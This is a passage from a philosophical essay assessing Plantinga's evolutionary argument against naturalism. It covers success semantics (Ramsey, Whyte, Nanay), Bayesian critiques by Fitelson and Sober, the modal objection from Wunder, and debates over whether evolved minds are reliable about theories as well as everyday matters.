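Davidson could restrict the premise to matters that would be the same whether or not the interpreter existed, such as whether a rabbit is present. This would exclude the existence of an omniscient being and so block the unwanted proof, but it would not address the omnignorant interpreter. In 1999 Davidson said he regretted the whole idea, which "does not advance my case".

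Plantinga's main answer to Davidson is that Davidson has shown, at most, that we can't understand another creature unless we suppose that most of its beliefs are true. There could still be creatures with mostly false beliefs, and we could be among them. This answer doesn't depend on the omniscient interpreter.

This answer falls short because Davidson argued about more than how we understand people. He also held that a sentence has no content unless someone could interpret it from scratch, and he had an argument about causes that Pritchard considers the real basis of his view. Davidson thought that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever regularly causes it, so a belief regularly caused by rabbits is about rabbits. But the light from the rabbit and the pattern on the speaker's retina also cause the belief, so he needed a reason to pick out the rabbit. His reason was that when a second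 creature reacts to both the rabbit and the first creature's reaction, the two chains of causes meet at the rabbit. He called this triangulation and held that no creature could have thoughts without it.

To resist this argument, Plantinga has to deny that causes determine content even in simple cases, and he does, since his creature in the bathtub believes it is eating mangoes when it is looking at an alligator. So the disagreement is about what makes a brain state a belief about something, and his remark about understanding others doesn't settle it. Many people will also doubt Davidson's claim about the second creature, which implies that an animal that had always lived alone could not believe anything.

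Even if Davidson is right that most of our "plainest beliefs" about what exists cannot be false, this tells us little about beliefs in atoms or in God. The philosopher Michael Williams raised a further problem using the example of a brain in a vat, whose experiences all come from a computer. The omniscient interpreter would take the brain's utterances to be about events in the computer, so they might be mostly true, but the brain would still be badly mistaken about its situation. A naturalist who relied on Davidson could therefore say that most of her plain beliefs are true, but not what sort of world they describe.

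### Dennett and Stich on useful beliefs

Daniel Dennett based his account of belief on how we predict behaviour. To predict what a chess computer will do, its opponent assumes that it "wants" to win and "knows" where the pieces are, and works out its best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. We ask what a thing ought to believe, given its surroundings, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and we expect it to act accordingly. If such predictions work well enough, Dennett held, the thing really has those beliefs. In *Success Semantics*, Shojaeenejad (2017) takes the patterns behind these predictions to be real tendencies in the creature, so its beliefs are more than a convenience for the person interpreting it.

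An interpreter who follows this method will attribute mostly true beliefs, because a creature in good working order ought to believe the truths its senses make available to it. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), Dennett also appealed to evolution, claiming that the capacity to believe would have no survival value unless it were a capacity to believe truths.

Stephen Stich disagreed. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), he imagined a man called Harry who rightly believes that his flight leaves at 7.45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If Harry had thought it left an hour later, he would have lived. Harry's death was bad luck, but Stich also described a case in which error is repeatedly useful. Like Lemos's overcautious birds, an animal that takes food to be poisonous on slight evidence will often be wrong, but it may outlive a more accurate rival. An interpreter who looks for beliefs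 that make sense of useful behaviour may therefore attribute beliefs that are useful but mostly false.

As with the birds, Dennett's interpreter can say that the animal believes only that there is a risk, which is true. But if she chooses this description because it makes the belief true, she has assumed what she needed to show. She needs a rule for deciding what the animal believes that doesn't already favour true beliefs.

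### Ramsey's chicken

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested such a rule in 1927, in a passage quoted in *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012). In his example, a chicken refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. This is useful if the caterpillars are poisonous; otherwise the chicken gives up a meal for nothing. Ramsey proposed that any set of actions that is useful if and only if p might be called a belief that p. The belief would be true if p, "i.e. if they [the actions] are useful".

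Whether this settles Stich's case depends on how we measure usefulness. Suppose that one caterpillar in ten is poisonous, and that eating a harmless one is worth 1 to the chicken and eating a poisonous one is worth −100. Eating them all would average (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 100) = −9.1 per caterpillar, and refusing them all would average 0, so the chicken does better to refuse. But if we go caterpillar by caterpillar, refusing was useful only one time in ten, so the belief "this one is poisonous" was usually false. If we look at the habit over the chicken's whole life, refusing is useful as long as more than one caterpillar in 101 is poisonous. That holds here, so a belief with that truth condition is true. We can't tell from Ramsey's remark which measure to use.

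### Whyte's definition

In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended Ramsey's idea to all beliefs, including those that people express in words, which Ramsey had left out. Whyte's definition of a truth condition amounts to this:

C is the truth condition of belief B if and only if, for every desire D, C guarantees that the action B and D would together cause fulfils D.

Strictly, C has to be the weakest condition that guarantees success. Otherwise "C, and today is Tuesday" would qualify too. Success here means getting what one wants, which is not the same as surviving. Harry wanted to catch his plane and did, so his action succeeded.

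A single action rarely reveals a belief's content, because the action's success usually depends on several things. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) discusses the belief that the water in a pot is boiling, and the first two rows of this table come from that discussion.

| Desire | Action | Conditions for success |
|---|---|---|
| To cook some pasta | Put the pasta in | The water is boiling and the pasta is not rotten |
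| To mark 100°C on a thermometer | Put the thermometer in | The water is boiling and not too salty |
| To sterilise a glass jar | Put the jar in | The water is boiling and the jar does not crack |

Rotten pasta doesn't affect the thermometer, and salt doesn't affect the pasta. All three actions share the condition that the water is boiling, so that is the belief's content. The variety of actions matters because pasta will cook in water a few degrees below boiling. If the belief led only to cooking, we might conclude that its content is only that the water is very hot.

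The same method applies to Plantinga's prehistoric Paul, who thinks that every plant and animal is a witch. Suppose he looks at a fruit and believes "that witch is good to eat". He eats it when he is hungry, hands it over when he wants to feed his child, and uses it as bait when he wants to catch a pig. All of this works if the fruit is good to eat, whether or not it is a witch. By Whyte's definition, the belief therefore means only that the fruit is good to eat, and it is true. If Paul also wanted rain and asked the fruit to provide it, he would need a real witch to succeed, so his mistake about witches would make him fail.

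On this theory, no tribe could have nearly all false beliefs and still succeed in nearly all its actions. Plantinga can reply that this is a reason to reject the theory. People plainly can believe in witches and still eat the same food as everyone else, and it seems wrong to say that their beliefs are hardly about witches at all. The reply is persuasive when applied to people who talk about witches, but less so when applied to a creature without language, since nothing it does would distinguish a belief about a witch from a belief about a fruit.

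### Other beliefs, desires and luck

Simon Blackburn pointed out that a true belief can't guarantee success if its holder has "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head". Someone who rightly believes the cookies are in the cupboard won't find them if she is wrong about where the cupboard is. Defenders answer that success gives us the truth condition of a whole set of beliefs, and we can work out what each belief contributes by comparing different sets, as in the table. Nanay compares this to solving simultaneous equations.

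Desires are a harder problem, since Whyte's definition relies on them and they have content too. It would be circular to define a desire by the outcome it would bring about if the person's beliefs were true. In 1991 Whyte proposed starting from basic desires. A basic desire is for whatever both makes it go away and makes the person more likely to repeat what they did. A blow to the stomach might end a craving for cherries, but the craving isn't for a blow, because being hit wouldn't make the person more likely to seek another.

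Shojaeenejad objects that fake chocolate with the right taste and crunch would satisfy a desire for chocolate in this sense, even though the person wanted real chocolate. The proposed solution is to start with desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste, and build up to more complicated beliefs and desires.

This changes how we understand the Paul who runs away from the tiger because he wants to pet it. He never pets it, so his action is adaptive but unsuccessful, and Whyte's definition alone allows for such a person. But if getting away ends Paul's urge and makes him more likely to run next time, then by Whyte's account of desire he wanted to get away, and he was right that running would achieve this. On Shojaeenejad's version, he may have wanted only to stop feeling afraid. His belief that running will bring relief is true, but it is much more modest than a belief about what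 tigers do to people.

The opposite problem is that an action can succeed by luck even though the belief behind it is false. In an example from González de Prado Salas, a man wants to catch the four o'clock train to London. He thinks it leaves at five, but his watch is an hour fast, so he catches it. His two mistakes cancel out, much as a death wish cancelled out one backwards belief in Law's hominid. Whyte answers that a single action can succeed on a false belief, but a belief must be true if all the actions it might lead to are to succeed. If the man told a friend with an accurate watch to meet him on the platform at five, the friend would miss the train. Using a belief in varied ways therefore exposes lucky errors, but a creature that only ever used this belief to catch that train would go on being lucky.

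### Unforeseen obstacles

In 1994, Robert Brandom made what is probably the most serious criticism. Even if all of a person's beliefs are true, her action may fail because of something she has never thought about. She may be right about which cupboard holds the cookies and where to find it, but discover that it is locked. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and that this belief is false if the cupboard is locked.

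Nanay finds the reply unsatisfactory on either reading. If it means that people need the extra belief in order to act, it is wrong, because they only need to not believe that there is an obstacle. People also try things that they know may fail. If the extra belief is instead whatever else must be true for the action to succeed, then true beliefs guarantee success by definition, and we have learned nothing about content.

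González de Prado Salas thinks the second charge goes too far, since we could still learn something by comparing actions. But different actions may share obstacles. Very low air pressure, which makes water boil at a lower temperature, would spoil both the pasta and the thermometer reading, and so would someone knocking over the pot. However many actions we compare, a shared obstacle may remain, and then we can't tell whether its absence is part of the belief's content. Animals and young children are especially hard to interpret this way because they use a given belief for so few things.

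This is a serious fault in a definition of truth conditions, but it gives Plantinga only limited help. Whenever the actions succeed, all the shared conditions hold, so the belief is true whether its content is that the water is boiling or that the water is boiling and the air pressure is normal. Plantinga needs a belief whose content has nothing to do with the conditions for success, such as the one about mangoes, and Brandom's objection doesn't supply one. The objection does leave him free to say that something other than success determines content.

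Blackburn's own version gives up the guarantee. He holds that part of a belief refers to a thing if, when actions based on the belief succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. An action that fails because a cupboard is locked is no counterexample, since the condition covers only successful actions. González de Prado Salas replies that a bird's success in catching an insect also depends on the state of the atmosphere. Whether we mention the atmosphere in explaining the catch depends on what we want to know, but the content of the bird's mental state surely doesn't.

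Nanay weakens the theory in two ways. He requires only that a correct representation makes success more probable, and he applies this only to the states that directly guide movement. To show that these states are not beliefs, he describes a person throwing a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything to the left. She misses, practises until she can score, and misses again when she takes the goggles off. Nanay says her beliefs about the basket stay the same throughout, so something else must have changed.

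González de Prado Salas answers with the example of a frog in the northern hemisphere that flicks its tongue at a fly. The frog is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is where the frog aims. But the frog is also more likely to catch the fly if the fly is somewhere in the northern hemisphere, and nobody thinks the frog represents that. We can't solve the problem by choosing the condition that raises the probability most, because that condition would include the absence of wind and falling leaves. Even if Nanay could meet this objection, his theory wouldn't count against Plantinga, who already accepts that animals need accurate indicators of their surroundings but denies that these indicators are beliefs.

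Peter Godfrey-Smith had a more general worry about defining content by success. Naturalists want to say that our ancestors succeeded because their beliefs were true, but this explanation seems empty if truth is just whatever makes actions succeed. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues that such theories still allow content to explain success. That seems right when a belief has many uses. If a belief's use on other occasions has determined that it is about boiling water, the fact that the water is boiling today can help explain why today's pasta is cooked.

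### How much truth follows

Suppose each of a creature's actions depends on five beliefs and, luck aside, succeeds only if all five are true. If 90 percent of its actions succeed, at least 90 percent of the beliefs it acts on are true, counting a belief each time the creature uses it. That is well above Plantinga's threshold of three quarters. But a predator may thrive on three kills in ten attempts. If one of the five beliefs is false in each failed attempt, 86 percent of the beliefs it acts on are true. If all five are false in each failed attempt, only 30 percent are true. Natural selection favors creatures that do better than their rivals, whatever their rate of success.

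Getting what one wants must also go together with survival, and for Harry it did not. It usually will, because creatures that want things that would kill them leave fewer descendants if they are good at getting those things. Selection should therefore favour useful desires along with the beliefs that help to satisfy them. This supports the naturalist, but it is a claim about what evolution probably did, and neither Davidson's theory nor Whyte's can establish it.

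The range of a creature's actions matters too. If a frog does nothing with flies except eat them, its success can't show whether it believes "there is a fly" or "there is food". Its beliefs may be mostly true, but only because they have so little content. A person who can also swat a fly, breed flies or use one as bait has a more definite belief about the fly, and would discover more ways of being wrong.

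Some beliefs guide hardly any action except talk. A man may use a theory about the origin of the universe only to impress his friends, and he will succeed if they are easily impressed. Taken literally, Whyte's definition would then make the man's theory true if his friends are easily impressed, which is absurd. Something else must give the belief its content, so his success is no evidence that it is true. Similarly, people who argue for naturalism usually want to persuade an audience, and they can do that whether or not there is a God.

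## Do the formal probability arguments hold up?

If creatures can act successfully while holding many false beliefs, P(R|N&E) may be low. In *Warrant and Proper Function*, Plantinga used a low value in both his main argument and his "preliminary" one, which concludes that N&E is probably false. The preliminary argument is easier to check because it needs only a theorem about probability, not an account of defeaters.

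### The preliminary argument

Bayes' theorem relates the probability of a hypothesis, given some evidence, to the probability of that evidence, given the hypothesis. With N&E as the hypothesis and R as the evidence, it reads:

P(N&E|R) = P(R|N&E) × P(N&E) / P(R)

P(N&E) is the prior probability of N&E, before we take R into account, and P(N&E|R) is its posterior probability. Plantinga argued that P(R|N&E) is low, and he put P(R) close to 1 because we believe R. The posterior must then be low whatever the prior is. If P(R|N&E) is 0.41, his later estimate, and P(R) is 0.99, the posterior cannot exceed 0.41/0.99, or about 0.41. He added that traditional theism makes R very probable and has a prior "comparable" to that of N&E.

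Fitelson and Sober objected to the value of P(R). We can rearrange Bayes' theorem for any hypothesis H:

P(H|R) / P(H) = P(R|H) / P(R)

The left side is the factor by which R raises or lowers the probability of H. Since P(R|H) is at most 1, a P(R) of 0.99 means this factor is at most about 1.01. Even if God's existence guaranteed reliable minds, R could raise a starting probability of 0.5 for theism only to about 0.505. If P(R) were exactly 1, R could not support any hypothesis.

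Fitelson and Sober use the example of a wet pavement, which is evidence of rain because pavements are usually dry. Suppose it rains on 8 days in 100, rain always wets the pavement, and the pavement is wet on 10 days in 100. Seeing a wet pavement then raises the probability of rain from 0.08 to 0.8. If we gave the wet pavement a probability of 1 because we can see it, it would no longer be evidence of rain. Plantinga treated R, the claim that our minds are reliable, in this way. He used how sure we are of R, but he needed to know how probable it was beforehand.

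### What the priors must be

Plantinga's figures also contradict one another on a natural reading. If N&E and theism are the only serious candidates and have similar priors, each prior is about 0.5. Writing T for theism, P(R) is a weighted average:

P(R) = P(R|N&E) × P(N&E) + P(R|T) × P(T)

Even if theism makes R certain, this gives (0.41 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = 0.705, which is well short of 0.99.

Adding a third hypothesis removes the contradiction, but that hypothesis must have nearly all of the prior probability and predict R. Theism would then be almost as improbable as naturalism. Plantinga suggested to Fitelson and Sober that "comparable" could instead mean only that a person does not believe the two priors are very different. Such a person might place both between 0.05 and 0.95 and be unable to say more.

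This makes the figures consistent only if naturalism is very improbable from the start. For P(R) to reach 0.99, the prior of N&E must be at most 0.01/0.59, or about 0.017. With a prior that low, the posterior of N&E would be about 0.017 even if evolution guaranteed reliable minds, so Darwin's doubt would hardly matter. The argument would persuade only people who already thought naturalism very improbable.

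### Plantinga's correction

In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) admitted that he had confused the unconditional probability of R with its probability given our background knowledge. R is nearly certain given what we know, including that people find their way home and predict eclipses. But every term in Bayes' theorem must assume the same background knowledge. If we include this knowledge throughout, P(R|N&E) will not be low, because creatures that predict eclipses are probably reliable however they came to exist, but if we leave it out, P(R) is no longer close to 1.

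Nunley (2005), in *A Defense of Alvin Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, reports that Plantinga considers the preliminary argument repaired since 2000. Nunley summarises the argument as a comparison: reliable minds are likelier if theism is true than if naturalism is, so they are evidence for theism. Fitelson and Sober had already shown how to state such a comparison without any value for P(R). P(T|R) is greater than P(N&E|R) exactly when

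P(R|T) × P(T) > P(R|N&E) × P(N&E)

This version is coherent, but its conclusion is modest. Suppose that P(R|T) is 0.9, P(R|N&E) is 0.41, and theism and N&E are the only candidates. Someone who begins with a probability of 0.5 for N&E should lower it to 0.31. Someone who begins with 0.9 should lower it only to 0.80 and will remain a fairly confident naturalist. Fitelson and Sober doubt that such priors have any objective basis. If the priors merely express how confident people are, neither person has made a mistake.

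Fitelson and Sober also object that the same reasoning would let us replace any scientific theory that involves chance. Quantum mechanics may make an experimental result very probable, but the hypothesis that God willed that result makes it certain. This objection is less damaging than it looks, because God might have willed any of the other results, and a hypothesis tailored to the actual one deserves a low prior probability. The belief that God made human beings in his image, as creatures capable of knowledge, was not tailored in this way, since it is much older than the theory of evolution.

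Plantinga often calls P(R|N&E) inscrutable, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. He can say so in the main argument if not knowing the probability is enough to create a defeater, but the preliminary argument needs a low value. If P(R|N&E) could be anything from 0.2 to 0.9, someone who initially gives N&E a probability of 0.5 might have to lower it to 0.18 or might not have to change it at all.

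### Splitting reliability into subjects

People are not equally reliable about everything. We may be very good at simple perception, but psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have found that people make systematic errors in reasoning. Fitelson and Sober therefore propose replacing R with a list of claims, R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>n</sub>, each stating how reliable we are about one subject or in one kind of situation. Plantinga does not object to dividing R this way.

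Adding true details to the premises can reverse the result of an argument about probabilities, though it does no harm in a deductive argument. Suppose that R has a probability of 0.9 given theism and 0.4 given N&E, and that, if our minds are reliable overall, the particular mixture of strengths and biases found in human beings has a probability of 0.1 given theism and 0.3 given N&E. The full description of our minds then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 given theism and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 given N&E, so it favours naturalism even though R alone favours theism.

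These numbers are invented, and a theist may dispute them. Fitelson and Sober claim only that theism has no obvious advantage once we describe the evidence in full. A biologist would not be surprised if people were good at practical matters that affect survival and worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. It is less clear why an all-knowing and benevolent God would give people biased minds. A theist can suggest reasons, but Fitelson and Sober reply that one can construct a theology to predict anything.

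They also point out that a good theory can give a low probability to a long list of facts taken together. Suppose N&E gives each of n claims a probability of 0.99, and the claims are independent given N&E. The probability that they are all true is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is about 0.37 for 100 claims and below 0.01 for 500. Nobody would reject a theory for that, since it made each claim almost certain.

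This observation does not help a naturalist who accepts that P(R|N&E) is low. R requires only that most of our beliefs are true, not that every detail on a long list is correct. If evolution made us very likely to be reliable about each of 500 subjects, we would almost certainly be reliable about most of them, and P(R|N&E) would be high. The example does show that a low probability does not by itself count against a theory. We also need to know whether a rival theory makes the same evidence more probable.

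### Screening off

In philosophy of science, one fact "screens off" another from an outcome if, once we know the first, the second makes no difference to the outcome's probability. On Churchland's view, behaviour screens off the truth of beliefs from their evolution, but Fitelson and Sober pointed out that true beliefs may still be more likely to evolve.

The table gives some invented probabilities that fit this description.

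| | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| Produces adaptive behaviour | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Evolves if the behaviour is adaptive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Evolves if the behaviour is not adaptive | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Evolves overall | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The two middle rows are the same for true and false beliefs, so once we know whether the behaviour is adaptive, a belief's truth doesn't affect its probability of evolving. But true beliefs produce adaptive behaviour more often. A true belief evolves with probability (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.34, and a false one with probability (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18. If the two kinds were equally common to begin with, the probability that an evolved belief is true is 0.34/(0.34 + 0.18), or about 0.65.

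That probability is above 0.5 but below Plantinga's threshold of 0.75. Harsher selection could raise it to 0.75 at most, because a true belief is only three times as likely as a false one to produce adaptive behaviour. It would reach 0.75 if beliefs that produce maladaptive behaviour never evolved, since the bottom row would then be 0.3 and 0.1.

The outcome therefore depends entirely on the two figures in the top row. If truth made no difference to whether behaviour was adaptive, they would be equal and selection would leave the proportion of true beliefs unchanged. Plantinga's stories about Paul and the witches, and his claim that the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour, are all reasons to think the figures are nearly equal. Churchland's remark is not, because it would be just as true if they were far apart.

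The result also depends on the starting mixture. If false beliefs were three times as common as true ones at first, the same selection would leave only 39 percent of evolved beliefs true. The objection that selection needs actual variants bears on this mixture, and Plantinga answered it in 2003. According to Nunley, he said he needed to assume only that faculties producing mostly false beliefs were "not much" less likely to arise than faculties producing mostly true ones. He argued that whenever a true belief is available to a creature, a false one is too. If his critics reject all such estimates, he said, they should call the probability inscrutable.

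The fact that every true belief has a false denial doesn't establish how often mutation produces a brain that regularly believes the denial. The reply is stronger as a way of shifting the burden of proof, because Fitelson and Sober don't know which faculties our ancestors had either, so they can't use that history to show that P(R|N&E) is high.

Fitelson and Sober also argue that if God started evolution and has since acted only through it, the evolutionary process screens off God's activity, so reliable minds are exactly as probable with God as without. On this view, Plantinga's comparison between theism and naturalism requires a God who also intervenes. That requirement seems too strict, because a God who foresaw which mutations would follow from different starting conditions could choose the conditions that lead to reliable minds and never intervene again. But a God who left the mutations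 to chance would give a theist no advantage in the comparison.

### If God exists necessarily

Plantinga holds that God exists either in every possible world (every complete way that things could have been) or in none. Wunder (2015), in *The modality of theism and probabilistic natural theology*, argues that this view and the evolutionary argument together appear to imply that God's existence is impossible.

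The difficulty comes from the usual definition of conditional probability:

P(A|B) = P(A&B) / P(B)

If it had never snowed, the commuter who recorded snow and late buses could not have worked out how often the bus was late when it snowed, because she would have had to divide by zero. Suppose that God exists in every possible world. Then naturalism is true in no possible world, so its objective probability is 0, and P(R|N&E) is 0/0, which is undefined. There is no unknown value to find, so the probability is not inscrutable either. So if Plantinga is right that P(R|N&E) is low, God does not exist in every possible world. But Plantinga also holds that God exists in all possible worlds or in none, and the two claims together imply that God exists in none.

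| | P(N) | P(R given N&E) | P(R given theism) |
|---|---|---|---|
| God exists in every possible world | 0 | Undefined | Equal to P(R) |
| God exists in no possible world | 1 | Equal to P(R given E) | Undefined |

The table takes N to be only the denial of God, without materialism. In each row, one of the two probabilities being compared, given theism or given naturalism, is undefined. The other is trivial, because conditioning on something certain leaves a probability unchanged. The preliminary argument therefore fails either way. The same problem affects any argument that compares how well theism and naturalism predict something, if its proponent means objective probabilities and thinks God's existence is either necessary or impossible.

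Wunder's problem prevents Plantinga from consistently asserting the first step of his own argument, but it does not show that a naturalist may trust her mind. If God's existence is not contingent, P(R|N&E) is undefined only if she is wrong that there is no God. If she is right, the second row applies, and P(R|N&E) is the probability of reliable minds given evolution, which is well defined and may be low.

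Neels reaches a similar conclusion by asking what an objective probability might be. If it is how often something is actually the case, a probability below 1 for God's existence would mean that God sometimes does not exist, whereas traditional theists believe that God is eternal. If it is the proportion of possible worlds in which something is true, God would be missing from some of them. The same follows if it is a tendency for something to happen, measured by how often it happens in nearby possible worlds.

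### Changing the rules of probability

A defender of Plantinga can reject the definition that causes the trouble, because some systems of probability, including one that Karl Popper devised, take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. One good reason to want such a system is that it allows conditions that have probability 0. Suppose we choose a point on the Earth's surface at random. The probability that it lies exactly on the equator is 0, because a line has no area. But if it does lie on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely one half.

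Neels thinks P(R|N&E) is still undefined in Popper's system, because the formula he derives for it again requires dividing by zero. This seems mistaken, because Popper's rule multiplies instead of dividing. When N has a probability of 0, the rule yields only the equation 0 = P(R|N&E) × 0, which any value of P(R|N&E) satisfies. The system can therefore assign a value directly, as with the equator.

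Neels's other objection is better. He considers a version of the system in which every claim has a probability of 1 given something whose own probability is 0. P(R|N&E) would then be 1, but Plantinga needs it to be low. Popper's system requires this for contradictions, but not for everything with a probability of 0. The equator is unlike a contradiction because a point could land on it. If God exists necessarily, naturalism could not have been true, though it may not contradict itself the way "it is raining and not raining" does. A theist may therefore be free to choose a low value for P(R|N&E), but she can't justify it by looking at possible worlds in which naturalism is true, because on her view there are none.

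### Epistemic probability

Another solution is to use epistemic probability, the degree of confidence that a person's information makes reasonable. The trillionth digit of pi is either even in every possible world or odd in every possible world, but someone who has not calculated it may still reasonably give a probability of one half to its being even. In the same way, a person who is unsure whether God exists can give naturalism a probability above 0, even if either theism or naturalism is necessarily true. P(R|N&E) is then well defined for that person.

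In 1993 Plantinga said that his argument could use either objective or epistemic probability, though he preferred objective. By 2011 he had said that he did not mean epistemic probability. Neels thinks that Plantinga has no choice, but that the change has a drawback. Plantinga would then need the principle of indifference to rule out naturalists who are confident of the common-sense view of belief and action, and Neels argues that this principle conflicts with Plantinga's view of religious belief.

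Plantinga holds that a person may rationally believe in God without inferring it from anything else, just as we believe there is a tree in front of us. Neels argues that someone with no inferential reason to choose between God's existence and non-existence would, by the principle of indifference, have to give each a probability of one half, which is too low for belief. But seeing a tree gives us a reason to believe in it without any inference, and Plantinga can say the same about religious experience. Neels has a stronger point when he says that a naturalist may hold the common-sense view in the same non-inferential way. Plantinga would then need an argument against that view, and the principle of indifference does not provide one.

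Neels also suggests dropping probabilities and saying that our faculties would be unreliable if naturalism and evolution were true. Plantinga already accepts reasoning from impossible suppositions, so he could say this while believing that God exists necessarily. But this claim is much stronger than the one he has defended, because it does not follow from a probability of 0.41, let alone from an inscrutable one.

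Hendricks (2018), in *Response to Wunder*, keeps objective probability but replaces the supposition of naturalism with a claim that follows from naturalism and is also compatible with theism, such as the claim that no god guided the evolution of our minds. This could be true even if God exists necessarily, since God might have chosen to leave evolution alone, so its probability need not be 0. Plantinga can then ask how probable reliable minds are if it is true. This seems the best of the repairs, because Plantinga's reasons for thinking this probability is low were always about the absence of guidance. A theist who thinks God left evolution alone would have to answer the same question.

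## Are evolved minds reliable about tigers but not about theories?

P(R|N&E) is a single probability that our minds are reliable, covering everything from spotting predators to doing cosmology. Several of Plantinga's critics prefer to assess reliability one subject at a time, as Fitelson and Sober proposed, and so reach a middle position. They think natural selection made our ancestors fairly accurate about things like tigers, where mistakes were dangerous, but guaranteed little accuracy about physics or metaphysics (the study of what ultimately exists).

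If evolved minds were reliable about things like tigers, a naturalist could trust most of her everyday beliefs. But naturalism and evolutionary theory are not everyday beliefs, and accepting them did not help our ancestors escape predators. Someone could therefore grant that we are reliable about tigers and still argue that naturalism undermines itself.

### From survival to true belief

De Cruz, Boudry and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary approaches to epistemic justification*, compare arguments that use evolution to support our beliefs with arguments that use it to debunk them. Boudry and Vlerick set out the general form of the supporting argument roughly like this:

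1. Organisms have to interact with their surroundings to survive and reproduce.
2. An organism's beliefs guide this interaction.
3. So an organism's beliefs affect how well it survives and reproduces.
4. True beliefs are, overall, better guides to action than false ones.
5. Beliefs depend on structures in the brain.
6. So natural selection weeds out brain structures that produce false beliefs.
7. Natural selection is the main force in evolution.
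8. So evolution produces creatures whose beliefs are mostly true.
9. So our belief in evolutionary naturalism is justified.

Plantinga mainly attacks step 4. Stich attacked step 7, arguing that selection has limited power. The right mutation may never occur, and chance events such as floods kill fit and unfit animals alike. Like the genetic link between anaemia and malaria resistance, these limits could explain some flaws in evolved minds, but they could hardly explain an animal that couldn't recognise its food.

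De Cruz and colleagues think the supporting argument works best for common sense, which includes trust in perception and the belief that other people have minds. They also answer Darwin's question about whether anyone would trust a monkey's convictions, citing an experiment in which rhesus monkeys sorted pictures shown for 80 milliseconds into food and non-food. The monkeys were right about 90 percent of the time, even with items they had never seen before. Plantinga could say that the monkeys have accurate indicators of food and not true beliefs about it. The experiment can't rule that out, but it shows that an evolved brain can apply a useful distinction correctly to new cases.

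Step 9 does not follow from the first eight steps, even if they are sound. A creature with thousands of true beliefs about food, paths and neighbours could have mostly true beliefs and still be wrong about every theory it has considered.

### The Milvian bridge

Wilkins and Griffiths (2012), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, ask which subjects the supporting argument covers. They call a link between truth and evolutionary success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle in 312 that the emperor Constantine was traditionally said to have won because his Christian beliefs were true. A subject has a Milvian bridge if the facts about it bear on the evolutionary success of beliefs about it in a way that makes it reasonable to accept and act on the beliefs our evolved faculties give us.

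Wilkins and Griffiths think common sense has such a bridge. They think forming true beliefs is how cognition increases fitness, so they reject the claim that selection favours fitness and not truth. They compare this to frogs that signal by waving a leg instead of calling. We can sensibly ask whether selection favoured leg-waving because it is quiet or because other frogs can notice it in a noisy place. The second answer is probably right, since leg-waving has evolved several times in species that live by noisy streams. But it would make no sense to ask whether leg-waving evolved to overcome noise or to increase fitness, because overcoming noise is how it increases fitness.

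Like Fales, they appeal to the brain's heavy use of energy. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but accounts for about 20 percent of its oxygen consumption. They find it hard to see what could make this worthwhile if not tracking the truth. They think this view is compatible with errors, because accuracy uses resources that an animal also needs for other things. They expect selection to give organisms "as much relevant truth as they can afford".

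The frog example refutes the slogan but doesn't answer Plantinga, because he can name an equally specific alternative to tracking the truth, namely moving the body appropriately. If a brain could do that with false beliefs, it would still be worth the oxygen it uses. The Milvian bridge for common sense therefore depends on the earlier replies to Plantinga, especially the claim that a belief's content is tied to the behavior it causes.

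Evolution gives us no direct reason to trust scientific beliefs, since being right about quantum mechanics didn't help our ancestors have more children. Wilkins and Griffiths think it gives us an indirect one. If we can trust common sense, we can use it to assess scientists' methods and evidence, and so come to trust their conclusions. They find no such reason, direct or indirect, to trust religious beliefs, because the truth of those beliefs plays no part in the leading evolutionary explanations of religion.

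In the blog post *What, however, is the EAAN?*, Wilkins (2012) said that metaphysical beliefs in general have no fitness value beyond making their holders socially acceptable. A reader objected that the same seems true of the belief that the Andromeda galaxy is 2.6 million light years away. Wilkins replied that scientific beliefs could make a practical difference in the right setting, and that science as a whole has helped people survive. A better answer, based on the indirect bridge, is that we trust the figure because of how astronomers measured it, and those measurements are good evidence whether or not the belief helps anyone survive.

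Vlerick and Broadbent (2015), in *Evolution and Epistemic Justification*, agree that general scepticism about evolved minds is wrong, but warn against assuming that a mind reliable about one subject is reliable about another. Most of us can judge where a thrown stone will land. Yet we intuitively assume that rest is the natural state of objects and that a moving object contains a force that keeps it going. Newton's physics contradicts both assumptions, but they serve us well because friction stops nearly everything we push. Vlerick and Broadbent conclude that selection secured only "shallow" truths in the "narrow" setting where our ancestors lived.

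### Blondé's narrower argument

Blondé (2023), in *EVAAN*, uses this limit to rebuild Plantinga's argument. He defines natural entities as those that the methods of the empirical sciences can reveal as explanatory, and naturalism as the view that all and only these exist. A metaphysical belief is one about whether some class of non-natural entities exists. His argument is:

1. If N&E is true, metaphysical beliefs are unreliable.
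2. N&E is a metaphysical belief.
3. So if N&E is true, the belief in N&E is unreliable, and N&E is self-defeating.

Blondé grants that if N&E is true, beliefs we can check by observation are often reliable. He suggests that our ancestors chose leaders and mates partly for their intelligence, which they judged by whether what a person said was true. A cow that mistakes an electric fence for a poisonous snake loses nothing, but a person who said the same would look foolish. Similarly, if Paul told his companions that the tiger was the signal for a race, their questions might expose his mistake.

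Blondé supports the first premise with a story about selection and some evidence from present-day disputes. In the story, beliefs that nobody could check did not impress anyone, and thinking about them used scarce energy and sometimes led to delusions. Selection therefore did nothing to make such beliefs accurate, and may even have suppressed true ones.

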